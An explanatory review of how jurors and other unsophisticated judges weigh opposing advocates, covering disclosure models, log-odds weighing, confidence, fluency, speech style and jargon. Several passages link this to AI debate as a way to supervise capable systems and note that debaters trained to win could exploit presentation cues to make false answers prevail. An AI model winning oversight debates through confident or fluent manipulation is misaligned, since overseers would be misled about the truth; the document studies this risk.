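# How unsophisticated judges weigh conflicting claims from opposing advocates

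## What a judge of two opposing cases has to do

In common-law trials, competitive debating and much political argument, two advocates argue opposite sides of a question and a judge decides between them. An advocate is a party who argues for an assigned or self-interested side, whether or not that side is true. The judge may be a juror, a professional judge, a survey participant or an AI model. Defenders of this arrangement expect it to bring out the truth, because each advocate has a reason to expose what the other would rather hide. Doubts centre on unsophisticated judges, who cannot check most claims independently and do not fully allow for the advocates' motives and tactics. Such judges may respond to evidential merit, which is how strongly the available evidence favours one side, apart from how it is presented. They may also respond to presentation cues, which are features of delivery,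 such as confidence, fluency, length or position, that can influence a verdict without adding evidence.

Researchers have applied this arrangement to artificial intelligence. In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a less capable or less informed judge picks one. Proponents hope that people could use debate to supervise systems that know more than they do. To see what an opponent adds, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong.

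Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, filmed a fictitious civil trial, Stevens v. Keen Co., adapted from real product liability suits. The plaintiff has cancer and blames polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), a family of industrial chemicals present at his workplace. The company concedes that he was exposed to them, so the jury must judge only whether they caused his illness. All the evidence on that question comes from two expert witnesses, a professor of biochemistry for the plaintiff and a professor of epidemiology for the company. In one version of the film, the biochemist testifies that laboratory animals developed "hepatomegaly, hepatomegalocytosis and lymphoid atrophy". Jurors cannot repeat the animal studies, and they have no independent way to learn whether other scientists would accept applying results from rats to a factory worker.

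Jurors often face this situation. In a 1991 survey of 529 civil trials, cited by Cooper and colleagues, Gross and Syverud found that experts testified in 86% of the trials. In 57% of the trials with experts, the two sides called opposing experts from the same general field.

### Why rivalry should help

The formal argument for rivalry comes from economics and is easiest to follow by starting with one interested party, such as a seller who cannot lie about a product but can be vague. The textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) uses the example of a food label reading "not more than 30% fat". A sceptical buyer assumes the worst, that the product has exactly 30% fat. A seller whose product has 20% fat therefore does better by stating the true figure, and the same reasoning applies to every product better than the worst one that fits the label. The buyer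 ends up where full information would have put her, even without a second seller.

That result depends on the buyer's suspicion. She has to know what the seller wants, what the seller might know, and what to conclude from an evasive answer. A trusting buyer who hears "not more than 30%" and pictures something around 15% is not protected. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when competition can replace this suspicion. They found that competition is not generally sufficient if the decision maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, but that it can reduce or even eliminate the need for prior knowledge and strategic sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. The core of the argument, as Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) put it in *Competition in Persuasion*, is that everything is revealed if, for every possible state of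 the world, someone wants that state known. In Stevens v. Keen Co., the plaintiff wants the jury to hear about every study in which animals sickened, and the company wants it to hear about every study in which they did not. Since someone wants to reveal each damaging fact, the juror doesn't have to work out what either side's silence means.

An advocate who wants a fact known can do little if they cannot produce evidence of it. Gentzkow and Kamenica illustrate this with two drug companies. Each drug has a 20% chance of working well for a given patient. Half the patients buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if the chance of high efficacy exceeds one half. Each company can publish full results on its own drug or publish nothing. If both stay silent, each sells to 25% of patients. If only one publishes, it sells to 20% and its silent rival to 40%. If both publish, each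 sells to 34%. Each company therefore sells more by staying silent, whatever its rival does, and the patients learn nothing. If each company can also publish results on the other's drug, full revelation becomes an equilibrium, meaning that neither company gains by departing from it. A trial is closer to this second situation, since either side may bring evidence on any part of the dispute.

The cost of disclosing evidence also affects how much a judge learns from opposing advocates. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) studies advocates who cannot lie but can withhold, and who each hold separate evidence that they can disclose at a cost. Each advocate discloses only evidence favourable enough to justify that cost. An advocate whose evidence is just at that threshold knows that if he stays silent, the judge will think worse of his case than it deserves. If an opponent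 may also speak, the first advocate expects the opponent's evidence, on average, to move the judge towards the first advocate's own belief, which repairs part of the damage from his silence. He therefore gains less by disclosing, and discloses less. The judge gains the opponent's evidence but loses some of the first advocate's, and in some cases ends up worse off than with one advocate alone. The effect reverses when concealing evidence costs more than disclosing it, for instance under a legal duty to disclose backed by heavy fines, and an extra advocate then always helps the judge.

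Both of these models, like that of Milgrom and Roberts, assume that the judge can trust any information the parties disclose. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) considers the many situations in which a party can misreport at a reasonable cost. The natural worry is that the judge will receive two contradictory reports and choose wrongly.

Even with honest evidence, the argument assumes a good deal about the judge. Gentzkow and Kamenica state that in their model no party can drown out another's information with useless messages, and the judge can process everything without effort. The worst an advocate can do to such a judge is to provide no information. In this literature, the naive decision maker whom rivalry protects is naive about motives. He never asks why a witness avoided a topic, but he correctly understands every document he is given. A juror who does not know what hepatomegaly is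 has a different handicap, and more disclosure does not remove it. The company's expert may well reveal the decisive weakness in the plaintiff's case, but this will not affect the juror's decision unless he recognises it as a weakness.

### Weighing evidence, and what a cue adds

Probability theory gives a standard for how a judge ought to treat what the advocates reveal. For each piece of evidence, the judge asks how much likelier it would be if one side were right than if the other were. That ratio is the likelihood ratio, and the odds after hearing the evidence are the odds before it multiplied by the ratio. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

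log-odds after the evidence = log-odds before it + log(likelihood ratio)

Log-odds here means the natural logarithm of the probability of an outcome divided by the probability of its opposite. Even odds are zero on this scale, and each piece of evidence raises or lowers the total. A juror in the PCB case might start at zero. The plaintiff produces an animal study whose result is four times as likely if PCBs cause this cancer as if they do not, which adds about 1.39. The company answers with a survey of exposed workers whose result is twice as likely if PCBs do not cause the cancer, which subtracts about 0.69. The total is about 0.69, or odds of two to one for the plaintiff, a probability of about 67%. How fluently each expert spoke does not affect the total. Adding the two numbers is correct only if the results are independent once the true answer is fixed, so two experts who rely on the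 same study count as one piece of evidence.

Real judges do not follow this rule exactly, and they can reach different verdicts on the same evidence. The log-odds scale is still useful for describing how often one side wins. Suppose the truthful side wins 60% of a large number of equally difficult disputes in which equally skilled advocates present their cases in the same way. Judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that pick the correct side, is then 60%. Guessing would give 50% if each side were correct equally often. The truth advantage, the extra chance of winning that an advocate gets from arguing the true side with skill held equal, is 20 percentage points, because the same advocate wins 60% of the time with the truth and 40% without it. The truthful side's log-odds of winning are log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41.

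Now add a term for presentation:

log-odds that the truthful side wins = evidence + cue × position

Position is +1 if only the truthful side uses the cue, −1 if only the false side does, and 0 if both or neither do. In this example, the cue is worth 0.5. These figures are hypothetical and only illustrate the arithmetic.

| Who uses the cue | Log-odds for the truthful side | Truthful side wins | False side wins |
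|---|---|---|---|
| Neither, or both | 0.41 | 60% | 40% |
| Only the false side | −0.09 | 48% | 52% |
| Only the truthful side | 0.91 | 71% | 29% |

A modest cue is thus enough to make the false side a slight favourite. If the cue appears on the true and false sides equally often, average accuracy is about 59%, barely below the 60% that judges reach without it, so anyone who tracked only accuracy would conclude that presentation hardly matters. But an advocate who argues the true side half the time, and who alone uses the cue, wins about 62% of these disputes instead of 50%. Clients who choose lawyers by their record, or developers who train AI models to win debates, would be rewarding its use. When both sides use the cue, the effects cancel and accuracy returns to 60%, so the danger lies mainly in unequal use.

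Judges are sometimes right to give a cue some weight. If truthful advocates show it more often than false ones do, it carries information of its own, and the likelihood-ratio rule can be used to calculate its weight. A cue that only one side displays should get a weight of 0.5 if that side is the truthful one about 62% of the time, and no weight if it is truthful half the time. How often confidence or fluency accompanies the truth is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a courtroom and everyday conversation.

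The example also shows how an experiment on presentation can mislead. A researcher who added the cue only to the truthful side would see accuracy rise from 60% to 71% and might recommend the cue as an aid to judgment. Another who added it only to the false side would see accuracy fall to 48% and call the same cue a trick. Each result would depend on which side got the cue. Researchers can avoid this problem by applying the cue to the true side in some trials and to the false side in others. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) did this with rhetorical manipulation in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. Half the gap between the two results, about 12 percentage points here, measures the cue's influence on verdicts, while their average measures how accurate judges are when the cue favours neither side. The design needs disputes with a known correct answer, which most real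 trials lack.

### When judges fall back on cues

The sum above gives the cue the same weight in every dispute, 0.5 of log-odds, which changes the win rate most when the evidence is close. If a truthful side would win 95% of the time on the evidence alone, a cue favoring the other side lowers that only to 92%. But there is good reason to think the weight itself changes with the judge's circumstances.

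That idea is central to two accounts of persuasion from the 1980s. Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model distinguishes a central route, on which people examine the arguments in a message, from a peripheral route, on which they respond to surface features such as the speaker's standing. Chaiken similarly distinguished systematic processing from heuristic processing, which relies on rules of thumb. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Elaboration Likelihood Model* explains that the route a person takes depends on motivation and ability. Someone who does not care about the question, or cannot follow the arguments, relies more on surface features.

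Cooper and colleagues summarise the classic demonstration of how motivation affects judgment, a 1981 experiment by Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman. Participants heard a case for compulsory final-year examinations, attributed either to a national commission on higher education or to a local high-school class. Those whom the proposal would not affect gave great weight to the source, while those with a personal stake ignored it and were more persuaded by better arguments. Ratneshwar and Chaiken demonstrated the effect of ability in 1991. Their audience examined the content of an easy message but judged a complex one by its author's apparent expertise.

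Neither experiment resembles a trial, where jurors usually want to get the answer right, hear from both sides, and face experts with fairly similar credentials. Cooper and colleagues designed the PCB case to test whether the same pattern appears under those conditions. They made four versions of the hour-long film and showed them to 54 mock jurors. The plaintiff's expert used either technical jargon or mostly plain words. The same expert either had degrees and a post from prestigious universities or had studied at obscure colleges and now taught at a large state university. Four graduate students in molecular biology confirmed that the technical and plain testimony conveyed equivalent information. The company's expert was eminent and used technical language in every version.

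With technical testimony, 91% of jurors found for the plaintiff when his expert was eminent and 64% when the expert was not. Eminence brought no advantage with plain testimony, where 64% found for the plaintiff with the eminent expert and 83% with the less eminent one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Jurors' estimates of the probability that PCBs had caused the cancer followed the same pattern, averaging 96% with the eminent expert and 49% with the less eminent one when the testimony was technical.

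Cooper and colleagues report p = .001 for the difference between 91% and 64%, but the groups had only 12 and 16 jurors, and a one-sided Fisher's exact test on the nearest whole numbers (11 of 12 against 10 of 16) gives about .09. On the log-odds scale that difference is about 1.9, nearly four times the cue in the worked example, but it would fall to 1.1 if one of the 11 jurors had voted the other way. The probability estimates are firmer evidence that credentials mattered more when the testimony was hard. The study does not show whether credentials misled jurors, because the case had no known correct answer and only the plaintiff's expert varied. Credentials are also less arbitrary than a speaker's smile, because eminent scientists may well be right more often.

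The explanation that jurors lacked the ability to evaluate the technical testimony is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Pilot participants rated that testimony much harder to understand, yet the jurors in the main experiment answered about seven of ten factual questions correctly, with no difference between the four versions. They may have remembered the statements without being able to evaluate them. The two-route accounts also don't explain why the modest expert tended to do better than the eminent one when the testimony was plain. Cooper and colleagues speculate that jurors disliked hearing an eminent scientist speak more simply than they had expected. The film also left out cross-examination, so the company's lawyer had no chance to make the biochemist explain his jargon.

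## How an advocate's confidence affects the verdict

A juror who cannot tell what a study of rats proves can still hear how sure each expert sounds. An advocate can sound confident without credentials or evidence, and many people trust confidence. *What People Believe about How Memory Works*, a 2011 survey of the US population, found that 37.1% of respondents agreed that one confident eyewitness should be enough to convict a defendant. All 16 memory experts who answered the same question disagreed.

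The confidence heuristic is the rule of thumb that a more confident speaker is more likely to be right. It assumes that people feel surer when they have better evidence, and that they speak about as confidently as they feel. If both assumptions hold, a listener who cannot see the evidence can follow whichever speaker sounds surer.

With honest speakers this is close to what probability theory recommends. Suppose one adviser gives answer X an 80% chance of being right, while another, relying on separate evidence, gives answer Y a 60% chance. Both are well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right. If X and Y started out equally likely, the judge can add the two claims on the log-odds scale:

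log(0.8/0.2) − log(0.6/0.4) = 1.39 − 0.41 = 0.98

The answer is X with a probability of about 73%, and a judge who simply followed the more confident adviser would also have picked X. If the second adviser has the same evidence but claims 90% confidence in Y, a judge who takes both advisers' figures at face value gets log odds of 1.39 − 2.20 = −0.81 and believes Y with a probability of 69%, although the evidence still favours X as strongly as before.

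Thomas and McFadyen named the confidence heuristic in 1995, in a purely theoretical paper. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, explain the 1995 model with two friends, Ava and Ben, who want to eat together when only Ava has heard which restaurant is better. If she sounds surer, Ben does well to defer to her, even if she gives no reason. Thomas and McFadyen showed mathematically that people reliably reach the best joint choice if they speak as confidently as their information warrants and believe others in proportion to their confidence. The result depends on a shared interest, because Ava then gains nothing by faking confidence. A used-car dealer who promises that a car has five more good years may well know more than his customer, but his confidence gives her little reason to believe him because he wants the sale.

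Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, arrived at the same term independently of the earlier paper. In three experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident, and the students tended to prefer the overconfident one. In the third experiment, the advisers' confidence also affected how many correct predictions the students thought each had made, even though the two always predicted the same direction and the overconfident adviser only added 15 percentage points of confidence. The students' choice can be read more charitably, because the advisers were right on 18 of 24 stocks, and each time they were right, the more confident forecast was closer to the outcome.

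### Partners with a shared goal

Pulford and colleagues tested whether people who know more are more confident and therefore more persuasive. In their first experiment, 28 pairs of students tried to identify a culprit among nine photographs of faces. Each partner had a computer-generated likeness of the culprit that the other could not see. On the critical trials, one partner's likeness was good and the other's resembled nobody in particular. The partners could talk for up to two minutes before each wrote down a choice. They earned 40p each for agreeing on the culprit, 20p each for agreeing on an innocent person and nothing for disagreeing.

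Students reported an average confidence of 70 out of 100 when they held the good likeness and 57 when they held the poor one. Pairs agreed on the culprit in 61% of trials and on someone else in 32%. The researchers counted agreement on the culprit as persuasion by the better-informed partner. The quality of the evidence accounted for roughly half the variation in persuasion (partial eta squared = .51). In a pilot study, people who saw only the poor likenesses and spoke to nobody picked the culprit 7% of the time. Students with the same likenesses did so 60% of the time after talking to a better-informed partner. Persuasion also led some students to the wrong answer, since people with good likenesses chose correctly 73% of the time alone and 66% after a discussion.

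The second experiment gave 41 pairs an easier task, judging which of two shapes was closer in size to a third. Pairs agreed on the correct shape in 86% of trials and on the wrong one in 8%. Pulford and colleagues report a Cohen's d of 3.95 for this difference, so the two averages were almost four standard deviations apart. A d of 0.8 is conventionally considered large. The figure overstates how much partners persuaded each other, because with only two shapes they will often agree by luck. In the pilot study for this task, people chose correctly 91% of the time with strong evidence and 53% with weak evidence. If one partner chose at each rate and they didn't speak, they would agree on the correct shape in about 48% of trials and on the wrong one in about 4%. Conversation therefore still added far more to correct agreement (roughly 38 percentage points) than to wrong agreement (3 or 4).

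In the third experiment, 39 pairs did the shape task either face to face or from separate rooms by instant messaging. The medium made no detectable difference, although the researchers had expected messaging to weaken the effect by removing tone of voice, gesture and facial expression. A judge who reads a written exchange may therefore be swayed by confidence as easily as one who watches the speakers. Across both groups, pairs agreed on the correct shape in 85% of trials and on the wrong one in 10%. Many conversations consisted of little more than a suggested letter and a reply. Students were the first to propose an answer on 73% of trials when they had strong evidence, and on 27% when they had weak evidence. Those who often proposed first also tended to get their way, even when their evidence was weak.

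These experiments are limited as evidence about advocates for two reasons. The researchers varied the evidence and let confidence vary with it, so they cannot fully separate the effect of sounding sure from the effect of describing a better likeness. More importantly, the partners shared a goal and neither could gain by misleading the other, as opposing advocates can, so the result does not transfer directly to advocates.

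*Confidence signalling aids deception in strategic interactions* (Pulford, Mangiarulo and Colman, 2025) reports a later experiment that changed the payments so that the better-informed partner could gain by misrepresenting his confidence. The task, given to 55 pairs, was again to compare shapes. The better-informed players again felt more confident, but on a substantial minority of trials they tried to deceive their partners, using the same signal that helps cooperating players coordinate.

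### What changes when errors are visible

To isolate the effect of confidence, an experimenter has to vary it separately from accuracy. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) did this in *Cheap talk and credibility*, where 184 participants guessed people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. A fictional adviser, who had supposedly seen a full-body picture, then named a ten-pound range and claimed to be, on average, either 95% or 30% sure of it. Participants could revise their guess before learning the true weight. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either always right or always wrong. Five more photographs followed with no stated confidence and no feedback.

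Participants then rated their adviser's credibility on a five-point scale. Accurate advisers scored 4.00 if they had sounded confident and 3.67 if they had not. Inaccurate advisers, whose mistakes were plain to see, scored lower if they had sounded confident (2.23) than if they had not (2.84).

Confidence hurt the inaccurate adviser's reputation more clearly than his influence. Sah and colleagues also measured how far participants moved their estimates towards the advice, from 0 for no movement to 1 for complete acceptance. Accurate advisers scored .84 and inaccurate ones .54, and confidence made no significant difference to either score. An advocate who needs one favourable verdict from a jury he will never meet again might not worry much about a low credibility rating.

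In their second study, 377 participants did a shorter version of the task. One group learned after each photograph how accurate the adviser had been, another never learned, and the third could buy the information for one lottery ticket. A perfect answer earned two tickets.

| Feedback on the adviser | Weight given to confident advisers | Weight given to unconfident advisers | Effect of the adviser's accuracy |
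|---|---|---|---|
| Free | .72 | .63 (difference not significant) | Accurate .82, inaccurate .53 |
| None | .93 | .60 | No difference (.77 and .79) |
| For sale | .77 | .54 | Not significant |

When feedback was unavailable or had to be bought, confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were right. Confidence also discouraged checking. Of the participants who could buy feedback, 53% did so at least once when the adviser was unconfident, but only 35% when the adviser was confident. Those who never bought any gave confident advisers a weight of .83 and unconfident ones .42. Buyers treated the two alike, though people who choose to pay for feedback may differ from non-buyers in other ways.

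It was reasonable for participants without feedback to put more trust in confident advisers. A listener who knows nothing else should normally move further towards an adviser who says he is 95% sure than towards one who says 30%. The experimenters had made confidence unrelated to accuracy without telling anyone. Their result shows that reasonable trust can do harm in such conditions, but not how often real advocates create them. Participants also had only one adviser at a time, so nobody had a reason to point out his mistakes.

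Tenney and colleagues had found a similar penalty for witnesses in 2007 and 2008, using written descriptions of court cases. Readers found a confident witness more credible than a hesitant one until they learned of a mistake. An error hurt the confident witness's credibility more, and readers then preferred the hesitant one. People assume that a speaker's confidence matches her accuracy until they learn otherwise, which Tenney and colleagues call a presumption of calibration.

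*You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* describes an experiment in which participants heard two witnesses to an accident, each of whom was right about one detail and wrong about another. One witness was confident both times, and the other only when she was right. Both then gave further testimony with full confidence. Adults who could concentrate believed the witness whose earlier doubts had been justified. Adults distracted by a second task believed the one who had always sounded sure, and so did five- and six-year-olds. Because each witness had made one error, participants could only tell them apart by remembering how confident each had been when she was wrong, which is hard for a juror who is also struggling to follow technical testimony.

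*Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context*, a 2025 review, reports that a witness's confidence in a real identification predicts its accuracy fairly well under "pristine" conditions, which broadly means that the procedure was fair and the confidence was recorded at the time. Confidence is harder to compare between witnesses, because some people sound surer than others about everything. The review also describes the effect of a witness's low confidence on mock jurors as modest, so the large effects in advice experiments may not apply to a trial with plenty of other evidence.

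### Rival advisers

Stanciu and Fiser (2022), in *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers*, asked whether people can correct for a known exaggerator when two advisers disagree. Sixty participants first watched a pair of fictional advisers make 120 judgments about which of two pictures showed a certain kind of alien, and learned the right answer after each one. In one of the pairings, the advisers were equally accurate but one overstated his confidence. Participants then placed 60 bets on cases where the advisers disagreed, without seeing the pictures and knowing only each adviser's answer and stated confidence.

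A judge who had learned from the first phase would have discounted the overconfident adviser by about 15 percentage points, following him only when he was at least that much surer than his rival. On average the participants discounted him by almost nothing, although individuals varied widely. But when the two advisers were equally confident and one was more accurate, participants favoured the more accurate one by about 13 points, close to the ideal 15, so they had learned who was right more often.

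Participants also said how sure they were of each bet. Their answers depended almost entirely on the confidence of the adviser they had followed. In the sum at the start of this discussion, the losing adviser's claim lowers the total from 1.39 to 0.98, but these participants behaved more as if they had heard only the adviser they followed.

Stanciu and Fiser's two advisers had no motive to exaggerate, and the researchers suggest that people might be more watchful with advisers who compete. The evidence on how competing advisers behave is clearer. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) ran experiments in which advisers tried to sell their advice. The advisers were overconfident even when they had no competition, and overconfidence helped them sell. When several advisers competed for customers, they exaggerated more.

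*Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving* (Hertz et al., 2017) tracked how advisers' stated confidence changed from one decision to the next. Two advisers competed for the attention of a client who had to say whether a coin lay in a black or a white urn. The advisers saw a grid of black and white squares whose proportions gave the probability, so the experimenters knew how confident each adviser should be. In this kind of task, the client chooses whom to follow in each round after seeing how confident and accurate both advisers were before, as *Blend in or stand out* describes for a later version. In the 2017 study, the 120 participants who acted as advisers greatly overstated their confidence (d = 1.56), and did so more in rounds when the client had picked the rival.

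The advisers exaggerated even though the client in such a task sees every outcome. One reason may be that a single outcome is weak evidence of a probability. An adviser who claims 90% when the evidence supports 60% will still be right more often than not. Detecting the exaggeration takes a long record of his claims, and a jury usually has only one case to go on.

Exaggerated confidence may still carry some information about who is more accurate. According to *Self-competence increases the willingness to pay for social influence*, advisers in this task raised their stated confidence when they thought they were more accurate than the rival but the client had ignored them. If such advisers are often right about being more accurate, the more confident adviser will still be the better one fairly often. Thinking they are more accurate is a weaker motive for lawyers and debaters who have to argue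 an assigned side, because they want to win whether or not they think they are right.

### Judges who distrust certainty

Not everyone takes confidence as a sign of knowledge. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. People who did poorly on it took high confidence as a sign of expertise. Those who did well tended to take it as a sign of incompetence, and thought moderately confident forecasters were more expert. This difference appeared both when participants rated one forecaster and when they chose between several, on topics including financial advice and sports results. It disappeared when the situation suggested that certainty was possible. This seems sensible, since a forecaster who is 99% sure of a football result probably misunderstands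 football, but one who is that sure of a train time may have read the timetable.

Older evidence casts some doubt on whether thoughtful judges are safe from overconfident advocates. Price and Stone's third experiment suggested that people with a greater need for cognition, who enjoy thinking hard, preferred the overconfident adviser more. Two of the 2018 experiments with pairs measured need for cognition, and neither found that it was related to persuasion. Enjoying thought is a different trait from resisting a tempting answer, which may explain the conflict.

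A judge who favours moderate advocates also gives them a reason to feign moderation. Palmeira and Heath found that forecasters seem more expert when their confidence varies from one prediction to the next, and that a forecaster can benefit from lowering his average confidence while varying it more. Varied confidence is some evidence of expertise, because real experts are surer of some things than others. But an advocate with a weak case can create the same impression by conceding two harmless points and claiming certainty about a third.

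The judge's own knowledge also matters. In two experiments reported in *Own and others' confidence in social information use* (2026), other people's confidence most influenced participants who were unsure of their own estimates. These participants had no information about how accurate the others were. An unsophisticated judge in a technical dispute is similarly unsure of the answer and has little information about each advocate's accuracy.

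### When confidence favours the false side

Confidence can help a false case only if it is easy to fake, but ease of faking is not quite enough. Suppose that truthful advocates sound certain in 60% of disputes, and that false ones, whose weaker evidence shows in their manner, sound certain in 30%. If each advocate's certainty is independent of the other's and only one sounds certain, that advocate is the truthful one 78% of the time. The judge should then give lone certainty a weight of 1.25 on the log-odds scale, and the confidence heuristic works well.

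Suppose false advocates learn to sound certain in 90% of disputes while truthful advocates don't change. When only one advocate sounds certain, it is then the false one 86% of the time. The correct weight on confidence is now −1.79, and a judge who still trusts confidence will usually pick the wrong side in these disputes. If truthful advocates respond by sounding certain just as often, the weight falls to zero and confidence no longer helps the judge decide who is right. False advocates therefore gain most when their opponents still admit doubts, as a conscientious scientist testifying in court might.

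Such bluffing hurts an advocate when the error is exposed before the verdict. Confident witnesses lost credibility in Tenney's cases because readers learned of a mistake while they were still deciding. Most juries never see the correct answer, and an error discovered after the trial does the advocate no harm in that case. An opponent can expose the mistake in cross-examination, as Sah and colleagues did with free feedback. But a juror who does not recognise it as a mistake only hears one confident speaker contradict another.

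## Fluent language, jargon, length and repetition

Advocates also differ in how easy they are to follow. Processing fluency is the ease with which a person reads, hears or understands a statement. People feel this ease but may not know its cause. A claim may be easy to follow because the listener has heard it before, because it fits with other things she knows, or only because the speaker is articulate. If she wrongly assumes that it fits with what she knows, she will judge it truer than the evidence warrants.

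Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed participants statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. Participants judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as guessing would predict, and the easy-to-read ones true more often than that.

Relying on fluency can be sensible in everyday life, because a familiar statement is more likely than average to be true. People probably hear that Paris is in France far more often than they hear it placed anywhere else, for example. This reasoning fails when someone has worked to make a claim easy to absorb, as any competent advocate on either side of a case will.

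### Powerful and powerless speech

For *The Power of Language*, Conley, O'Barr and Lind (1978) first taped all the criminal trials in the Superior Court of Durham County, North Carolina, in the summer of 1974, more than 150 hours of recordings. Some witnesses used many hedges ("I think", "kinda"), hesitations ("uh", "well"), polite forms such as "sir", and statements that rose at the end like questions. They also used words like "very" and "definitely" so often that the words lost their force. Poor and uneducated witnesses spoke this way most often, and women did so more than men, so the researchers called the style "powerless". Educated professional men and expert witnesses of both sexes tended to use a plainer, "powerful" style. Asked how long she had waited for an ambulance, a witness using the powerful style would answer, "Twenty minutes," while one using the powerless style might answer,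 "Oh, it seems like it was about, uh, twenty minutes."

Actors then recorded the same testimony in both styles, once with a woman as the witness and once with a man. The witness had been in an ambulance that collided with a car. The patient died, and the family was suing both drivers' sides. Each of 96 undergraduates heard one tape and rated the witness on scales from −5 to +5. The woman was rated 3.00 for convincingness in the powerful style and 1.65 in the powerless style. The man was rated 3.52 and 2.09. Competence ratings fell even further, from 2.61 to 0.85 for the woman and from 2.44 to 0.18 for the man. Both witnesses also seemed less intelligent and less trustworthy in the powerless style.

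Conley and his co-authors accept that style may sometimes help a juror, for instance when a witness hesitates because she is unsure or lying. But a witness who has always spoken hesitantly will hesitate even over facts she knows well, so her hesitation is better evidence of her schooling than of whether her testimony is accurate.

Warning jurors about speaking style did not help. In a repeat of the experiment, all participants heard a standard jury instruction. A third heard only that, a third were also told that people speak differently for many reasons, and a third were told this and given a description of several features of powerless speech. Averaged over the two witnesses, the powerful style raised convincingness ratings by about 2.4 points under the standard instruction, 1.9 under the general warning and 2.8 under the specific one. But the warnings let participants decide whether the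 style meant anything, so the result doesn't show what a firm order to ignore it would do.

More forceful speech is not always better. In another experiment, Conley and colleagues had a lawyer and a witness interrupt each other during cross-examination. Listeners rated the lawyer as less fair and less intelligent when he talked over the witness than when he gave way.

Other researchers, including Erickson, Lind, Johnson and O'Barr (1978), have found much the same effect on impressions of the speaker. It is harder to establish whether the style changes what people believe about the dispute. Hosman and Wright (1987) came closest to measuring a verdict in *The Effects of Hedges and Hesitations On Impression Formation*. In their simulated trial, speakers who rarely hedged or hesitated seemed the most authoritative and attractive, and hedges and hesitations also affected perceptions of guilt.

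Hosman, Huebner and Siltanen (2002), in *The Impact of Power-of-Speech Style, Argument Strength, and Need for Cognition*, gave 115 students a written speech in favour of raising parking fees by $100 a year. The speech used either strong or weak arguments, in either a powerful or a powerless style. The powerful speaker seemed more in control of himself and others, but style made no significant overall difference to attitudes towards the fee. Strong arguments raised those attitudes from 3.36 to 4.43 on a seven-point scale. A further analysis that separated direct from indirect effects did find a direct effect of style (.25, against .31 for argument quality). There was also an indirect effect in the opposite direction, because readers who thought well of the speaker's personal qualities tended to like his proposal less.

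The materials for this experiment also show how hard it is to vary style alone. In the powerful version of the strong speech, a professor reports that higher fees went with better facilities "in virtually every case", but in the powerless version he says only "in some cases". A reader who found the second version less persuasive would be responding properly to weaker evidence. Hedges often change the claim in this way, but an "um" usually doesn't.

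Earlier studies had produced conflicting results on whether a speaker's style affects persuasion. Gibbons, Busch and Bradac found no effect of style on attitudes in 1991. Sparks, Areni and Cox found one in 1998 when people heard or watched the speaker, but not when they read a transcript. According to a later summary by Hosman and colleagues, *The Effects of Powerful and Powerless Speech Styles and Speaker Expertise* (Smith, Siltanen and Hosman, 1998) found that frequent hesitations made highly expert speakers less persuasive but made no difference for other speakers.

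One possible explanation is that readers can go back over a transcript and concentrate on the arguments. Sparks and Areni (2008), in *Style Versus Substance*, tested this by limiting reading time. They gave 118 business students either five minutes or 20 seconds to read a testimonial of about 600 words for a computer scanner. The powerless version added 48 hedges, hesitations and tag questions such as "isn't it?" The strong version described a fast, cheap scanner with a five-year warranty, and the weak version described a slow, more expensive one with a 30-day warranty. The students then rated the idea of buying the scanner on a scale from 1 to 7.

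| Time to read | Strong arguments, powerful style | Strong arguments, powerless style | Weak arguments, powerful style | Weak arguments, powerless style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes | 5.68 | 4.42 | 3.70 | 3.04 |
| 20 seconds | 5.13 | 4.05 | 3.63 | 3.44 |

Across all conditions, attitudes averaged 4.50 with the powerful style and 3.74 with the powerless one. Extra reading time did not weaken the effect, contrary to what the explanation predicts. One reason may be that the hesitations drew attention to the speaker. With five minutes to read, students listed an average of 3.5 thoughts about the arguments after the powerful version and 1.4 after the powerless one. A hesitant advocate's good evidence may therefore lose some of its value because the judge thinks about it less.

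Even so, the strong arguments in the powerless style did better than the weak arguments in the powerful style, whether students had five minutes or 20 seconds. The arguments differed greatly in merit, since the good scanner took seconds per page and the poor one took minutes. In a closer dispute, style might have reversed the order. Each group had only 13 to 15 students, and each student read a single testimonial. None of these experiments had participants choose between a hesitant advocate and a fluent one, so they don't show how often style would decide such a contest.

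### Jargon

Some evidence suggests that people trust claims that are easier to understand, so jargon can hurt an advocate. Bullock and colleagues (2019) found that jargon made information about new technologies harder to process, and that this difficulty led readers to resist persuasion more and to see greater risks.

Yet jargon can also make a bad explanation seem better. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 participants. The experiments compared complete explanations with circular ones, which use their conclusion as a premise, and gave each in plain words or with jargon (Rogers and Shulman, 2025, *Scientific jargon can be 'satisfying' — but misleading*). An expert who testified that PCBs cause cancer because they are carcinogenic would be giving a circular explanation, since "carcinogenic" means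 "cancer-causing".

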